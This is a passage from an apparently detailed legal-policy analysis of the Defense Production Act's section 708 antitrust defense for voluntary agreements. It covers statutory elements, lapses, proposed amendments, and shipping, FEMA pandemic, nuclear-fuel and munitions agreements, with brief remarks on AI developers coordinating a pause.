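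The companies must show that the President, or the official acting for him, initiated the agreement and that the government approved it in accordance with section 708. Congress added the word "initiated" in 1991, so a plaintiff today would argue that a program like the 1951 credit agreement failed this test because the idea came from bankers. The statute does not settle how much a company may propose before the government is no longer the initiator, so companies are safest if officials take the first formal step and write the first draft.

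The words "in accordance with this section" also mean that the companies could lose their defense through a mistake they did not make. If the Energy Department gave only five days' notice of a drafting meeting, or the Attorney General never published his finding, the utility could argue that the approval was defective. The companies might reply that a small error in the Federal Register should not undo an approval that everybody relied on, but the text does not guarantee this.

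They must also show that they themselves complied with section 708, the agency's rules and the terms of the agreement, including the requirements for recordkeeping and meetings. The 1975 version required a company to have "fully complied," but Congress dropped "fully" in 1991. A court might read the change as permission to overlook trivial lapses, or it might decide that complying with a rule already means complying with all of it.

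The defense covers only conduct that was specified in the agreement or an approved plan, or was within its scope. If the plan allowed the manufacturers to divide up emergency orders, they would probably have a defense for sending one utility's emergency order to a different factory. They would have no defense for agreeing on the price of routine replacements, even if they did so at the same meeting and an Energy Department official there did not object.

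The scope requirement does not apply to conduct during the drafting, since there is no approved text yet to compare it with. But another sentence makes the whole defense unavailable unless the President or his designee "has authorized and actively supervised" the agreement or plan. Read literally, this could leave companies unprotected if talks that the government itself arranged collapse, because there would never be an agreement to authorize. It would be odd if Congress had meant this, because it expressly covered actions taken "in the course of developing" an agreement. A company joining difficult negotiations would still want a good record of the government's role in them.

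Active supervision is the element the companies control least. The statute does not define it, and a court might borrow from the Supreme Court's cases on state regulation, which use a similar phrase in the test for when private companies can rely on a state's approval. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), title insurers had jointly set rates that state officials could reject. The Court held that this power was not enough where the officials had not really reviewed the rates. By the same reasoning, an Energy Department employee who attended every meeting but never questioned an allocation might not be actively supervising. The manufacturers would then have no defense, however carefully they had behaved, so they have a strong interest in having officials question them and record the answers.

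Even when a company proves all this, the plaintiff can defeat the defense by showing that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws." This exception matters more for conduct that the plan permits, because most crude abuses, such as a secret price deal, would already fall outside the agreement's scope. If the plan let manufacturers allocate scarce steel among factories, and they used this power to drive a small competitor out of business, their conduct might be within the plan's terms and still lose protection.

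This exception replaced a requirement, in force until 1991, that the company prove it acted "in good faith." A single email in which a manager looked forward to a rival's troubles could have made that hard to prove. Now the plaintiff has to prove the improper purpose. In exchange, Congress added requirements of presidential initiation and active supervision, and it spelled out that the company must connect its conduct to an approved agreement or plan. The defense therefore depends more on the government's conduct than it did before 1991.

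The old defense covered "any act or omission to act," while the current one covers "any action taken." The change could matter for agreements to hold back, because a plaintiff could argue that the new text doesn't cover a company that delays a product under an agreement, since delay is mostly a failure to act. The argument is probably weak, because section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits the agreement itself, and making an agreement is an action. The provision on terminating agreements also still refers to protection for "any act or omission." Even so, companies considering a coordinated pause would want the plan to list the steps they must take, such as shutting down a training run.

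It is unclear whether any court has ruled on the defense in its current form, so a company would have to argue the questions above at trial and would risk treble damages if it lost. The utility could not avoid the defense by suing under a state antitrust statute, because the defense also covers "any similar law of any State," but foreign competition authorities are free to ignore it.

In 1991, Congress added a separate defense for breach of contract. If a transformer maker sends a finished unit to a blacked-out city and misses a delivery to another customer, that customer might sue. The manufacturer has a defense if the breach was "caused predominantly" by something it did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. It must still limit the customer's losses as far as it can, perhaps by lending the customer a smaller unit. The defense does not apply outside an emergency, a term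 that section 708 does not define.

### What counts as national defense

Until 2009 an agreement had to serve the country's defense "through the development of preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply." The expansion had to go beyond what essential civilian demand required. Congress was thinking about factories that could produce more for a war. An agreement on transformers to restore civilian power would have been hard to justify under this test, and an agreement to produce less of something would have been even harder to justify.

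The 2009 amendment replaced all of this with a single purpose, "to help provide for the national defense." The new wording does not require anyone to produce more. A plaintiff could cite the section's heading, which still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply," but courts generally turn to a heading only when the text is unclear.

The amendment made the Act's definition of national defense much more important. According to the Congressional Research Service, the term includes programs for "military and energy production or construction," help for other countries' militaries or critical infrastructure, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity." It also includes certain emergency preparedness work and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The transformer agreement would qualify under several parts of this definition.

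Some critics think the definition of "national defense" now covers nearly anything a President wants to do. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets administrations of both parties subsidize industries they favor. He objects mainly to the spending, and subsidies do different harm from antitrust defenses. But the same definition governs both, so each time Congress widens it to allow new spending, it also widens the range of agreements that could qualify under section 708, leaving the approval procedure as the main limit.

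### Expiry dates and the 2025 lapse

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Most of the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025, because Congress renewed it late.

The sunset clause, section 4564 in the same title of the U.S. Code, exempts section 708 and a few other sections, including the one that protects people who comply with DPA orders. It does not exempt the definitions. During a lapse, an agency could therefore still sponsor an agreement "to help provide for the national defense," but the Act would no longer define national defense, and section 708 defines only "antitrust laws" and "plan of action."

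A court would have to choose between the ordinary meaning of the words and the definition that Congress had allowed to expire. An agreement among missile makers would be safe under either, but the transformer makers' agreement would be less secure because it relies on the expired definition's coverage of energy and critical infrastructure.

They could reasonably argue that Congress meant section 708 to work as before, since it deliberately kept the section in force. They could also point to the sunset clause, which protects the carrying out of any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" entered into under the Act before the lapse. A voluntary agreement might count as a commitment, but this second argument would not apply to one made during the lapse.

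The plaintiff could also cite a provision of the 1975 law, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 708, which says that no part of the DPA grants immunity for acts "subsequent to the expiration or repeal of the Defense Production Act of 1950." A partial lapse is probably not an expiration of the Act, since section 708 and some other parts remain. But a company that wanted certainty would avoid signing a new agreement during a partial lapse.

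The DPA could next lapse on December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft temporary spending bill, set that expiry date in place of September 30. The House passed the bill 370 to 48 with the DPA extension still in it, according to *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a notice from ASA, a construction trade group. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

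Congress had not passed a replacement by the end of November. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers were discussing another temporary bill that would last into February or March. Such a bill could also extend the DPA, as the last one did. If Congress misses the deadline or leaves the DPA out, section 708 will again be in force without its definitions.

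### The bill that would loosen the drafting rules

The longer-term proposal is H.R. 7688, which a House committee passed unanimously in April 2026. It had no Senate companion as of August. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the temporary parts of the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031, keep section 708 permanent but renumber it as 308, and add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense.

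The most important change H.R. 7688 would make to voluntary agreements is to remove the paragraphs that require government-chaired drafting meetings, seven days' notice, public attendance and a verbatim transcript. It would also remove the ten-day minimum for consulting the Attorney General and the FTC, though officials would still have to consult both and get the Attorney General's approval. Agencies could keep these safeguards in their own rules, but the statute would no longer require them to.

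Under the bill, agencies could work faster, and companies would have fewer formalities to get wrong. But the bill would not change the defense, so companies would still have to prove that the government had initiated the agreement. A verbatim transcript of the first meeting is about the best evidence they could have of this, so well-advised companies might ask for one even if the bill became law.

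The rules for meetings after approval would remain, so a federal employee would still attend and the companies would still keep records. The public and the enforcement agencies would lose the most information about the drafting stage, when competitors decide which restrictions they want. They could read the finished agreement but might have no record of the alternatives the companies had rejected.

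The bill is also untidily drafted in places. The exception for destroyed infrastructure would still require the President to publish notices under two paragraphs that would no longer exist. Agencies would have to write their rules under section 309 of the renumbered Act, but that section would expire in 2031 while section 308 continued. An agency that had no rules when section 309 lapsed might therefore be unable to write any, and without rules it could not sponsor its first agreement.

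Another provision would send any civil action "challenging an action taken under this Act" to the federal appeals court in Washington. It is probably meant for suits against the government. But companies carrying out a voluntary agreement could argue that they were also taking action under the Act, and try to use the provision to move a customer's antitrust suit out of its local court. The provision may also conflict with the existing right to sue in district court over withheld records, which H.R. 7688 would leave in place.

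## Shipping agreements and the COVID-19 agreement, 1976 to 2025

Since Congress rewrote section 708 in 1975, its longest-lasting use has been in shipping. The US military owns too few cargo ships and tankers to supply a large war overseas, so it plans to hire more from private carriers. The Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, sponsors two voluntary agreements that support this planning, one for tankers and one for general cargo.

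In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, added an agreement on medical supplies for pandemics. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a review titled *Defense Production Act*. Of the agencies reviewed, only FEMA made a new agreement between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

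### Ships on call

Under the Voluntary Tanker Agreement, tanker operators promise to provide ships when the Maritime Administrator asks for them. An operator can do this by chartering a ship either to the Defense Department or to another participant. The second option helps explain why the companies want antitrust protection. Suppose the Navy needs a tanker that was about to deliver diesel to a commercial customer. The owner may have to borrow a ship from a competitor, and the two companies must discuss their schedules and customers to arrange this.

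Renewing the tanker agreement can be slow. The Maritime Administration's *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022) completed a process that began with a proposed text in 2019 and a public hearing in August 2020. The Justice Department did not publish its necessity finding until October 2022. With no emergency to speed it up, the renewal took about three years, even though the agreement had existed since the 1980s.

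The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement covers containers, vehicles and other dry cargo. "Intermodal" cargo travels by a combination of ship, rail and truck. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (1995) was intended to give the military access to whole shipping systems, including space on ships, cargo-handling equipment and management services.

The military first asks carriers to volunteer ships. If they offer too few, it can activate Stage I, then Stage II and Stage III, each of which calls up more of the capacity that carriers have committed. It can also activate only part of the agreement. Carriers settle contract terms for the first two stages in advance so that prices don't have to be negotiated when a war begins. Stage III is for a war that needs more ships than the earlier stages and the open market can supply.

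The Maritime Administration's *Application to Participate in the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (2025) excludes from all three stages any ship already on charter to the Defense Department. Otherwise planners might count the same ship twice. Dozens of US-flag operators have enrolled, from container lines to tug and barge companies. They have a commercial reason to enroll, because the Defense Department gives participants priority for peacetime cargo contracts.

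A planning group brings the carriers together with the Maritime Administration and US Transportation Command, which moves the armed forces. Some of its meetings are classified because they deal with war plans. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Meeting* reported one such meeting, held at an Illinois air base in January 2020, only after it took place. Carriers can discuss the ships and equipment that a deployment would need, but they negotiate contracts with the Defense Department separately. They may therefore learn more about one another's capacity than about one another's prices.

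The military does not appear to have activated either agreement in a crisis. Transportation officials told GAO that the agreements were useful because they regularly brought industry and government together to plan for a mass mobilization. This may well be true, but it is hard to test without a mobilization. The government can also requisition American-flag ships in an emergency, so the agreements are probably more useful for informing planners about what the ships can do than for securing the ships.

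In September 2024 the Justice Department again found that no less anticompetitive option would achieve the purpose of the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)*. The agreement now runs until October 1, 2029.

### Eight months to the first plan

By April 1, 2020, FEMA had the authority to sponsor a pandemic agreement, and hospitals were already short of masks and gowns. FEMA obtained the Attorney General's approval to consult companies. On May 12 it announced a public meeting, which it held on May 21. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) records that the agency then considered 34 public comments.

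Trade groups worried that FEMA would leave their members out. HDA (2020), which represents healthcare distributors, asked FEMA to include small regional and specialty firms as well as large public companies. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, also asked to take part.

Attorney General William Barr made the necessity finding on July 31, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). The notice and the agreement appeared on August 17. The agreement left the companies' specific obligations to later plans of action, and it barred the companies from acting until FEMA had activated a plan.

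The first meeting to carry out the agreement took place in October. FreightWaves' *FEMA launches 5-year supply chain plan for pandemic preparedness* reported that FEMA was still encouraging more companies to join. FEMA finalized the first plan, on masks, gowns and other protective equipment, on December 7, more than eight months after it received the authority (FEMA, 2020).

FEMA officials told GAO that the statute's waiting periods partly caused the delay, and in November 2024 the agency asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies. But FEMA already had rules for voluntary agreements, so those periods came to only 17 days. Ten weeks passed between the public meeting and Barr's finding, another 17 days passed before publication, and the first plan followed 16 weeks later. FEMA might have saved much of this time by drafting the first plan alongside the agreement, since the shortage of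 protective equipment was already clear in April.

FEMA's rules (44 CFR part 332) provide for an open meeting while an agreement is being developed. They also govern the closing of meetings, recordkeeping and the termination of agreements. The Maritime Administration, another sponsor, relied on these rules in its *Revisions to the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2007). A department with no rules of its own might be able to do the same and start sooner, although a plaintiff could argue that section 708 requires each sponsor to write its own.

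### What competitors could learn from one another

FEMA decided which organizations to invite, including manufacturers, distributors and trade associations. A participant first signed the general agreement and then a separate commitment for each plan it joined. Participants paid their own expenses and could leave on 15 days' notice, and FEMA could remove them at any time.

The agreement listed 12 objectives, such as forecasting demand, finding out where factories needed to expand, and sending supplies to the places that needed them most. Another was to sort out overlapping orders. Suppose a hospital needs 10,000 gowns and orders that many from each of three distributors, hoping one will deliver. The distributors see demand for 30,000 gowns and pass the inflated figure to the factories. The distributors could find the duplicates by comparing their customers' orders, but competitors would not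 normally share that information.

Companies would generally send sensitive information to FEMA, which would combine it and remove names before passing it on. They would share it directly with one another only when necessary and under close supervision. A company that received a rival's data could use it only for the plan, and had to take precautions such as internal firewalls or tracking who used it.

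When a company left a plan, FEMA would ask it to restrict access to the data and delete whatever it did not have to keep as a record. That exception was broad because participants had to keep their documents about the agreement for five years, including drafts, messages to one another and anything that incorporated data they had received.

FEMA's January 2021 fact sheet, *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics*, lists "pricing considerations" among the subjects companies could discuss with the government, along with supply problems and factory capacity. Price is usually the riskiest subject for competitors to discuss. The phrase could cover a distributor telling FEMA that imported gloves had tripled in cost, or several distributors discussing what to charge for them. FEMA's data safeguards would have allowed the first much more readily than the second.

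The Federal Register (2021) published four more plans in May 2021, covering test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases. Under the test-kit plan, companies could help allocate scarce goods among customers only in "exigent circumstances," and FEMA made the final decision. The plan also divided the work among six subcommittees, including separate ones for home tests, for swabs, and for pipette tips and the media used to transport samples. A company that made only swabs would have had little reason to hear about other companies' plans for home tests.

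A FEMA official or delegate chaired the meetings and decided what the group would do. Justice Department and FTC staff could attend, review proposed actions and warn participants if an action seemed to fall outside the antitrust protection. If the companies were unsure, FEMA could ask the Justice Department for an opinion. A court would not have to follow that opinion, but the companies would have an official answer before they acted. This process also created a record of active supervision, which the companies would need if anyone sued.

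### What the agreement delivered

FEMA published a sixth plan in February 2022, on moving medical supplies by different kinds of transport. It held a meeting under the plan on March 2 and canceled the six scheduled to follow. FEMA explained in *Meetings to Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708* (2022) that other efforts were addressing the plan's draft recommendations and that the transport situation had improved somewhat.

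FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement as a whole was well-intended but came too late to have a meaningful impact, and that it duplicated other work. GAO did not measure the impact independently, and it interviewed only a few trade associations. But agencies rarely volunteer that their own programs made little difference, so the officials' view deserves some weight.

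The government had already used other tools to manage scarce medical supplies. In April 2020 the President issued an order under Title I of the DPA to control their distribution, and officials used it to make two companies sell imported face masks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Several agencies also began meeting that spring because more than ten companies with priority orders were trying to buy the same meltblown fabric, a material used in N95 masks. FEMA had similar work in mind for the voluntary agreement, but government officials could do part of it without asking competitors to talk to one another.

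The agreement was due to expire on August 17, 2025. FEMA does not appear to have renewed it.

### Faster help from the Justice Department

Medical distributors had some antitrust assurance long before FEMA's agreement was ready. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe a plan and ask whether the Department would challenge it. An answer normally takes months, but in March 2020 the Department and the FTC said they would aim to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

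On April 4 the Department told five large distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA to find and deliver medical supplies. The companies had said they would not use the project to raise prices or reduce output. FEMA announced its public meeting on the voluntary agreement more than five weeks later. In July the Department gave a similar answer to six drug companies that wanted to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments.

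A business review letter gives much weaker protection than section 708. It states only the Justice Department's enforcement intentions at the time, which can change. It also gives no defense against other plaintiffs, such as a hospital that believes it overpaid for gloves.

The distributors could accept the weaker protection because their legal risk was fairly small. They wanted to bring in more supplies with the government's help and had ruled out using the project to raise prices. AI developers that wanted to share safety tests might be in a similar position, but a letter would do little to reassure developers planning a coordinated pause.

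### How much the evidence can show

The effect of these agreements is hard to measure because there are no good comparison cases. Medical supplies could have become easier to find after December 2020 because factories expanded or demand changed, regardless of what the companies did under FEMA's plans. The closest comparison is the eight months before the first plan, when distributors worked with FEMA under the business review letters. That cooperation shows that some joint work did not require section 708, but not what a voluntary agreement could have achieved if FEMA had prepared one before the pandemic.

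The evidence on competition has a similar gap. GAO studied how agencies used the DPA and what difficulties they had, but it did not set out to test whether the agreements raised prices or hurt smaller suppliers. The Attorney General and the FTC are responsible for those questions. FEMA's late start may have limited any harm as well as the benefit, since companies had less time to act on what they learned.

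Five of the seven departments in GAO's review did not use voluntary agreements between 2018 and 2024. Officials said they had other ways of working with industry or were still considering how the agreements could help them prepare for emergencies.

The shipping and medical agreements all concerned physical goods or their transport. Mehra argues that this has been the proper use of the DPA throughout its history, and objects to the Biden administration's use of it for broad government planning against future pandemics. But Mehra accepts that manufacturers can use voluntary agreements to plan for future crises. Shipping companies have done this for decades, and FEMA's agreement also allowed preparation for pandemics other than COVID-19. These precedents would help AI developers argue that they can coordinate before a disaster happens. They offer less support for a pause, because the government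 made these agreements mainly to obtain more supplies or transport, and under a pause, companies would produce less.

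## Agreements for nuclear fuel and munitions, 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which told the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies so that the country's reactors would not run short of fuel. The resulting agreement is the best recent example of the whole procedure, because dated notices in the Federal Register document almost every step. In June 2026, Trump made the same procedure available to munitions manufacturers.

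Nuclear fuel passes through a chain of plants owned by different companies. Mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, and conversion plants turn the concentrate into a gas. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors can split. Deconversion plants turn the gas back into a solid, and fabricators shape it into fuel. Recycling plants can recover usable material from the spent fuel.

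The United States is weak at several of these stages. It imports nearly all its uranium concentrate, and Russia has a monopoly on commercial production of the fuel for the next generation of reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). The US has also banned imports of Russian enriched uranium after 2027, S&P Global reported.

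The order asked in particular for companies to buy fuel together, and gave priority to those that had reached "objective milestones" for joint purchases of ordinary reactor fuel and of HALEU, a more highly enriched uranium for advanced reactors. Suppose five reactor developers each need a few tons of HALEU a year. No enrichment company will build a plant to supply just one of them, and none of them can finance a reactor without a fuel contract. Ordering together would give the plant enough customers, but it could also let the developers dictate prices, so their lawyers would want antitrust protection first.

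### The interim rule

FEMA issued its rules for voluntary agreements in 1981 with the consent of five other departments. The Department of Energy was not one of them, so it wrote its own rules, now 10 CFR Part 821. It published them on August 25, 2025, and they took effect on September 24, according to the Federal Register.

The Department issued the rule without first publishing a proposal. Section 709 of the DPA lets an agency issue a temporary rule without taking comments first when "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the normal procedure impracticable. The Department argued that waiting for comments would slow its work with industry. That argument is hard to reconcile with the three months it had just spent on a rule that, by its own account, only followed the statute. It accepted comments during the 30 days before the rule took effect. The August text was still in force in early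 June 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025).

The first paragraph of that text describes voluntary agreements as a way of expanding supply "beyond levels needed to help provide for the national defense," which echoes the purpose that Congress removed from section 708 in 2009. A later paragraph uses the current purpose. A group that wants more nuclear fuel probably satisfies both purposes, but an agreement to produce less would be hard to justify under the first.

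On the required presidential finding, the Department of Energy wrote that Trump had "effectively made such a finding" by signing the order, which suggests that the order does not use the statute's words. A court would probably accept this, because the standard in section 708 is easy to meet and the section prescribes no wording. An explicit finding in the order would still have spared the companies any argument over the point.

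### Eleven months to the first plans

The dates below come mainly from Federal Register notices and the Department of Energy's project page for the consortium, the department's term for the group of participating companies.

| Step | Date | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Trump signs Executive Order 14302 | May 23, 2025 | 0 |
| Energy Department publishes its interim rule | August 25, 2025 | 94 |
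| Rule takes effect | September 24, 2025 | 124 |
| Public meeting to develop the agreement | October 23, 2025 | 153 |
| Energy Department publishes a draft | November 17, 2025 | 178 |
| Comment period closes | November 24, 2025 | 185 |
| Justice Department makes its necessity finding | December 12, 2025 | 203 |
| Finding appears in the Federal Register | December 19, 2025 | 210 |
| Justice Department approves a revised agreement and three plans | April 17, 2026 | 329 |
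| Those findings appear in the Federal Register | April 23, 2026 | 335 |
| Approved agreement and list of signatories appear | July 6, 2026 | 409 |

The Department of Energy originally scheduled the public meeting for October 14 (*Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*, 2025). Notice of the later date appeared on October 15, eight days before the meeting and one day more than the statute requires. Most of the DPA had lapsed by then, but the Department could proceed because section 708 does not expire.

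Nuclear News' *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements* (2025) reported that the public had seven days to comment on the draft. The Justice Department made its finding 18 days after comments closed, so its review was not the main cause of delay.

The Department of Energy took 211 days to go from a working rule to approved plans. FEMA finalized its first plan 250 days after receiving its authority, even though it already had rules and faced the urgency of a pandemic. The statute's fixed waiting periods account for only 17 days in each case. Much of the remaining time presumably went into deciding what the companies should do, and looser notice requirements would not shorten that work.

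### Who may join and what they may do

A domestic company that supplies or buys nuclear fuel can apply by email to join the consortium, and the Department of Energy decides whether to accept it. The company may have a foreign parent, even though the consortium is meant to end reliance on foreign fuel. Universities and think tanks cannot become participants, but committees may invite outside experts as observers. The department's *DOE DPA Consortium FAQ* (2025) answers a question about how a rejected company could challenge the decision, but it mentions requests for more information and no appeal. Participants receive no money and pay their own expenses.

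The agreement covers the whole fuel chain and the companies that use the fuel, but it leaves most of the detail to plans of action. The November draft would give a participant working under a plan "a safe harbor to exchange information, collaborate and adjust commercial operations" for particular products and services. From December to April the companies had an approved agreement but no approved plan, so their protection would have covered little more than developing the plans.

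"Adjust commercial operations" could cover very different actions. A conversion plant might postpone maintenance so that an enrichment company does not run short, which would help the whole supply chain. Two enrichment companies might agree on which utilities each will serve, which is normally an illegal division of customers. Whether the antitrust defense covered either action would depend on what the relevant plan allowed.

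One questioner asked whether companies would share prices within the consortium to help develop the market. The Department of Energy answered that section 708 permits "some sharing of information" where the order's purposes require it, and advised companies to get their own lawyers. This answer neither allows nor rules out price sharing, so a cautious company would wait for a plan that mentions prices explicitly.

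The draft's term "safe harbor" also implies more certain protection than the law provides. The Energy Department's rule uses the word "immunity" in places. The Department of Justice described the protection more accurately in an April press release as a "limited antitrust defense."

Participants must keep their records for five years, including messages to other companies in the industry, and must mark any information they want the government to withhold from the public. The rule has no comparable provision for withholding information from other participants. It leaves safeguards like those in FEMA's medical agreement to the consortium's own agreement and plans. However, a company can meet the Department alone to hand over information, without following the usual meeting rules, if the Justice Department and the FTC promptly receive copies.

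Officials chair the drafting meetings and attend all later ones, as the statute requires. Under the rule, the Energy Department must also call each later meeting or approve it in advance. This requirement covers meetings where participants discuss problems, set policy or make decisions needed for the agreement, but it is not entirely clear whether it covers an informal phone call between engineers.

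Under the draft, the assistant secretary for nuclear energy leads the consortium. According to Exchange Monitor, a steering committee includes industry members and officials from the Energy Department, the Justice Department, the FTC and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Energy Department officials chair the committees, but company employees can help lead the smaller working groups.

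The Department also told applicants that the committees' work would "need to be driven by industry." This may be realistic, since the companies know the plants and the markets. But the antitrust defense requires the government to initiate the agreement and actively supervise it, so a plaintiff would cite the statement against a company claiming the defense.

### A necessity finding without reasons

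Gail Slater, the assistant attorney general for antitrust, made the first necessity finding in a letter to the Energy Department. The Justice Department's public notice repeats the legal test, describes the agreement's purpose and lists the stages of the fuel chain. It does not name any less restrictive arrangement that Slater considered or explain why one would have failed.

The government had some obvious alternatives. Congress had already redirected $2.72 billion toward domestic enrichment, which the Energy Department called critical but insufficient. The Department could also have collected each company's forecasts and published only the totals, so that enrichment companies could see expected demand without learning any one customer's plans. Slater's letter may address these options. Section 708 requires the Attorney General to publish the finding but not an explanation, so the notice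 probably satisfies the law. But a utility that later suspects the consortium of raising its fuel costs will learn little from the notice.

The notice also contains a mistake. It announces a finding about a voluntary agreement but quotes language from Slater's letter about a "plan of action." The April notice for the revised agreement has the same mismatch. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, since each notice's summary states the correct finding.

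The Energy Department seems to have been confident of the Justice Department's approval in April. Its *Defense Production Act Consortium* (2026), a meeting notice published on April 16, promised commentary on "approved Plans of Action" a day before the date on Justice's approval letter. The two departments had worked on the consortium for months, so Justice may have obtained any changes it wanted before the formal decision, but the public record does not show whether it asked for any.

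### The April revision

In September 2025 the Department of Energy planned seven committees, each with its own plan of action (Department of Energy, 2025). Six were for stages of the fuel chain, and the seventh was for the companies that use the fuel.

The Department of Justice's April notice describes three plans under the revised agreement. "Material Sufficiency" covers mining and milling, conversion and enrichment. "Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization" covers fabrication, deconversion, recycling and reactors. "Human Mobilization" has subcommittees on the workforce, supply chains, and economics and finance. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, made a separate necessity finding for the plans, but the notice in the Federal Register (2026) again gives no specific reasons for it.

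Combining the stages makes sense because a conversion company can't plan its output without knowing how much gas the enrichment companies will take. But a broader plan can bring more conduct within the antitrust defense, and it puts companies from several stages on one committee. The nuclear subcommittees, like the narrower ones in FEMA's test-kit plan, could limit this if they don't share sensitive information outside their own groups.

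The third plan differs most from the original design because it covers workforce and finance, which are not stages of the fuel chain. Employers may have good reason to discuss a shortage of welders, but that discussion can easily turn to wages, and an agreement to hold wages down would normally be illegal. A discussion of how to finance new plants could reveal which competitors are about to build one. The plan would need to set limits on these discussions.

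### Closed meetings and a target for 2033

The companies were meeting regularly before the Justice Department approved any plan. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements* (2026) lists 25 online meetings in March 2026, each an hour or less. The steering committee also met for three and a half hours. The Department of Energy closed all of these meetings to the public because the companies were likely to discuss trade secrets and confidential business information.

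The Department's rule requires notice of a closed meeting within ten days after the meeting. This notice appeared on April 9, in time only for the three meetings held on March 31. It came 37 days after the first meeting, which was held on March 3.

It is also unclear which rules applied to the meetings. The Department said they concerned carrying out the agreement and "any subsequent Plans of Action." If the companies were drafting those plans rather than carrying them out, the Department should have given a week's notice and kept a verbatim transcript. A customer suing the companies years later might use these lapses to attack their defense, although the companies had no control over when the Department published its notices.

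More closed meetings followed in May, on subjects including reactors, mining and the workforce. PolicyRisk's *DOE Holds Secret Nuclear Fuel Talks All Month* (2026) summarized the official notice. "Secret" is a little strong, since the government announced the meetings, but outsiders could not hear what the companies said.

The Department held the public launch on April 23, when the consortium included more than 90 companies. The campaign has three goals for 2033, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The first is a secure and cost-competitive domestic fuel supply. The second is to speed up advanced reactors and "close the fuel cycle" by reusing spent fuel. The third is to explore how the DPA could help with workforce, finance and innovation. The consortium planned to work in 60-day "sprints."

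These goals are vague, and the date, 2033, is six years after the last year in which the US allows Russian enriched uranium. The consortium may help companies plan new plants, but utilities will need other suppliers well before then. New enrichment plants take years to build, so it is too early to tell whether the agreement has increased the fuel supply.

The approved agreement and the list of signatories appeared on July 6, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance*. The signatories it names include the uranium producer Cameco, the enrichment company Centrus, reactor developers such as Oklo and NuScale, and utilities such as Constellation, so the Department did not limit membership to companies that already run plants. The article's optimism about the companies deserves some caution because it comes from VettaFi, which earns a fee from a nuclear investment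 fund.

### Munitions

Trump signed a memorandum on munitions on June 11, 2026, after Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial base policy, had spent nine months pushing for voluntary agreements. Trump made the finding explicitly, writing "I hereby find" and repeating the statute's threat test. He cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to obtain. The Jerusalem Post reported that solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems were among the most constrained parts. The administration was also trying to refill stockpiles after military operations against Iran.

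On June 16, the day the memorandum became public, Cadenazzi told an audience in Washington that voluntary agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*. "Collude" was a poor choice of word, because companies usually collude in secret and at their customers' expense, whereas here the main customer, the Defense Department, would be running the meetings. The department would pay much of the bill for any price fixing, so it has a good reason to prevent it. The government had less at stake in the oil agreements, where most of the buyers were private.

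Cadenazzi wanted to bring all the makers of solid rocket motors together. He said the Pentagon had complained for years of having too few makers, and that 10 to 12 companies now wanted to enter the business. He would ask the companies how he should approach the market, and he hoped they could better coordinate their plans for investment and production. They might also discuss engineering, materials, electronics and the certification of new parts.

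He told reporters that these conversations "can't happen across companies unless we provide the framework." This is too strong for some of his examples. Competitors can usually discuss training or a slow certification process without breaking antitrust law, if they avoid prices and business plans. Discussing investment is much riskier. If a dozen companies tell one another how much capacity they intend to build, some may decide to build less, and the Pentagon could end up with fewer motors or higher prices.

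The memorandum delegated authority to the Defense Secretary but did not itself protect any company. The Defense Department would still need the same approvals as Energy. Defense consented to FEMA's 1981 rules, so it might be able to use them instead of spending months writing its own, as Energy did. Even if it started on June 11 and matched Energy's 211 days, munitions makers would not have approved plans until January 2027. Notices of the drafting meetings and the necessity finding would have to appear in the Federal Register, so outsiders should be able to follow the department's progress.

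### Shared bottlenecks and established companies

Cadenazzi and the Energy Department have a reasonable case for these agreements when every company is waiting for another to expand first. A missile maker cannot increase production if it cannot get igniters, and an igniter supplier may not expand without knowing that rocket motors will also be available. Each company knows only about its own part of the problem. The government can buy more missiles or subsidize one factory, but it may learn about the next shortage only when production stops.

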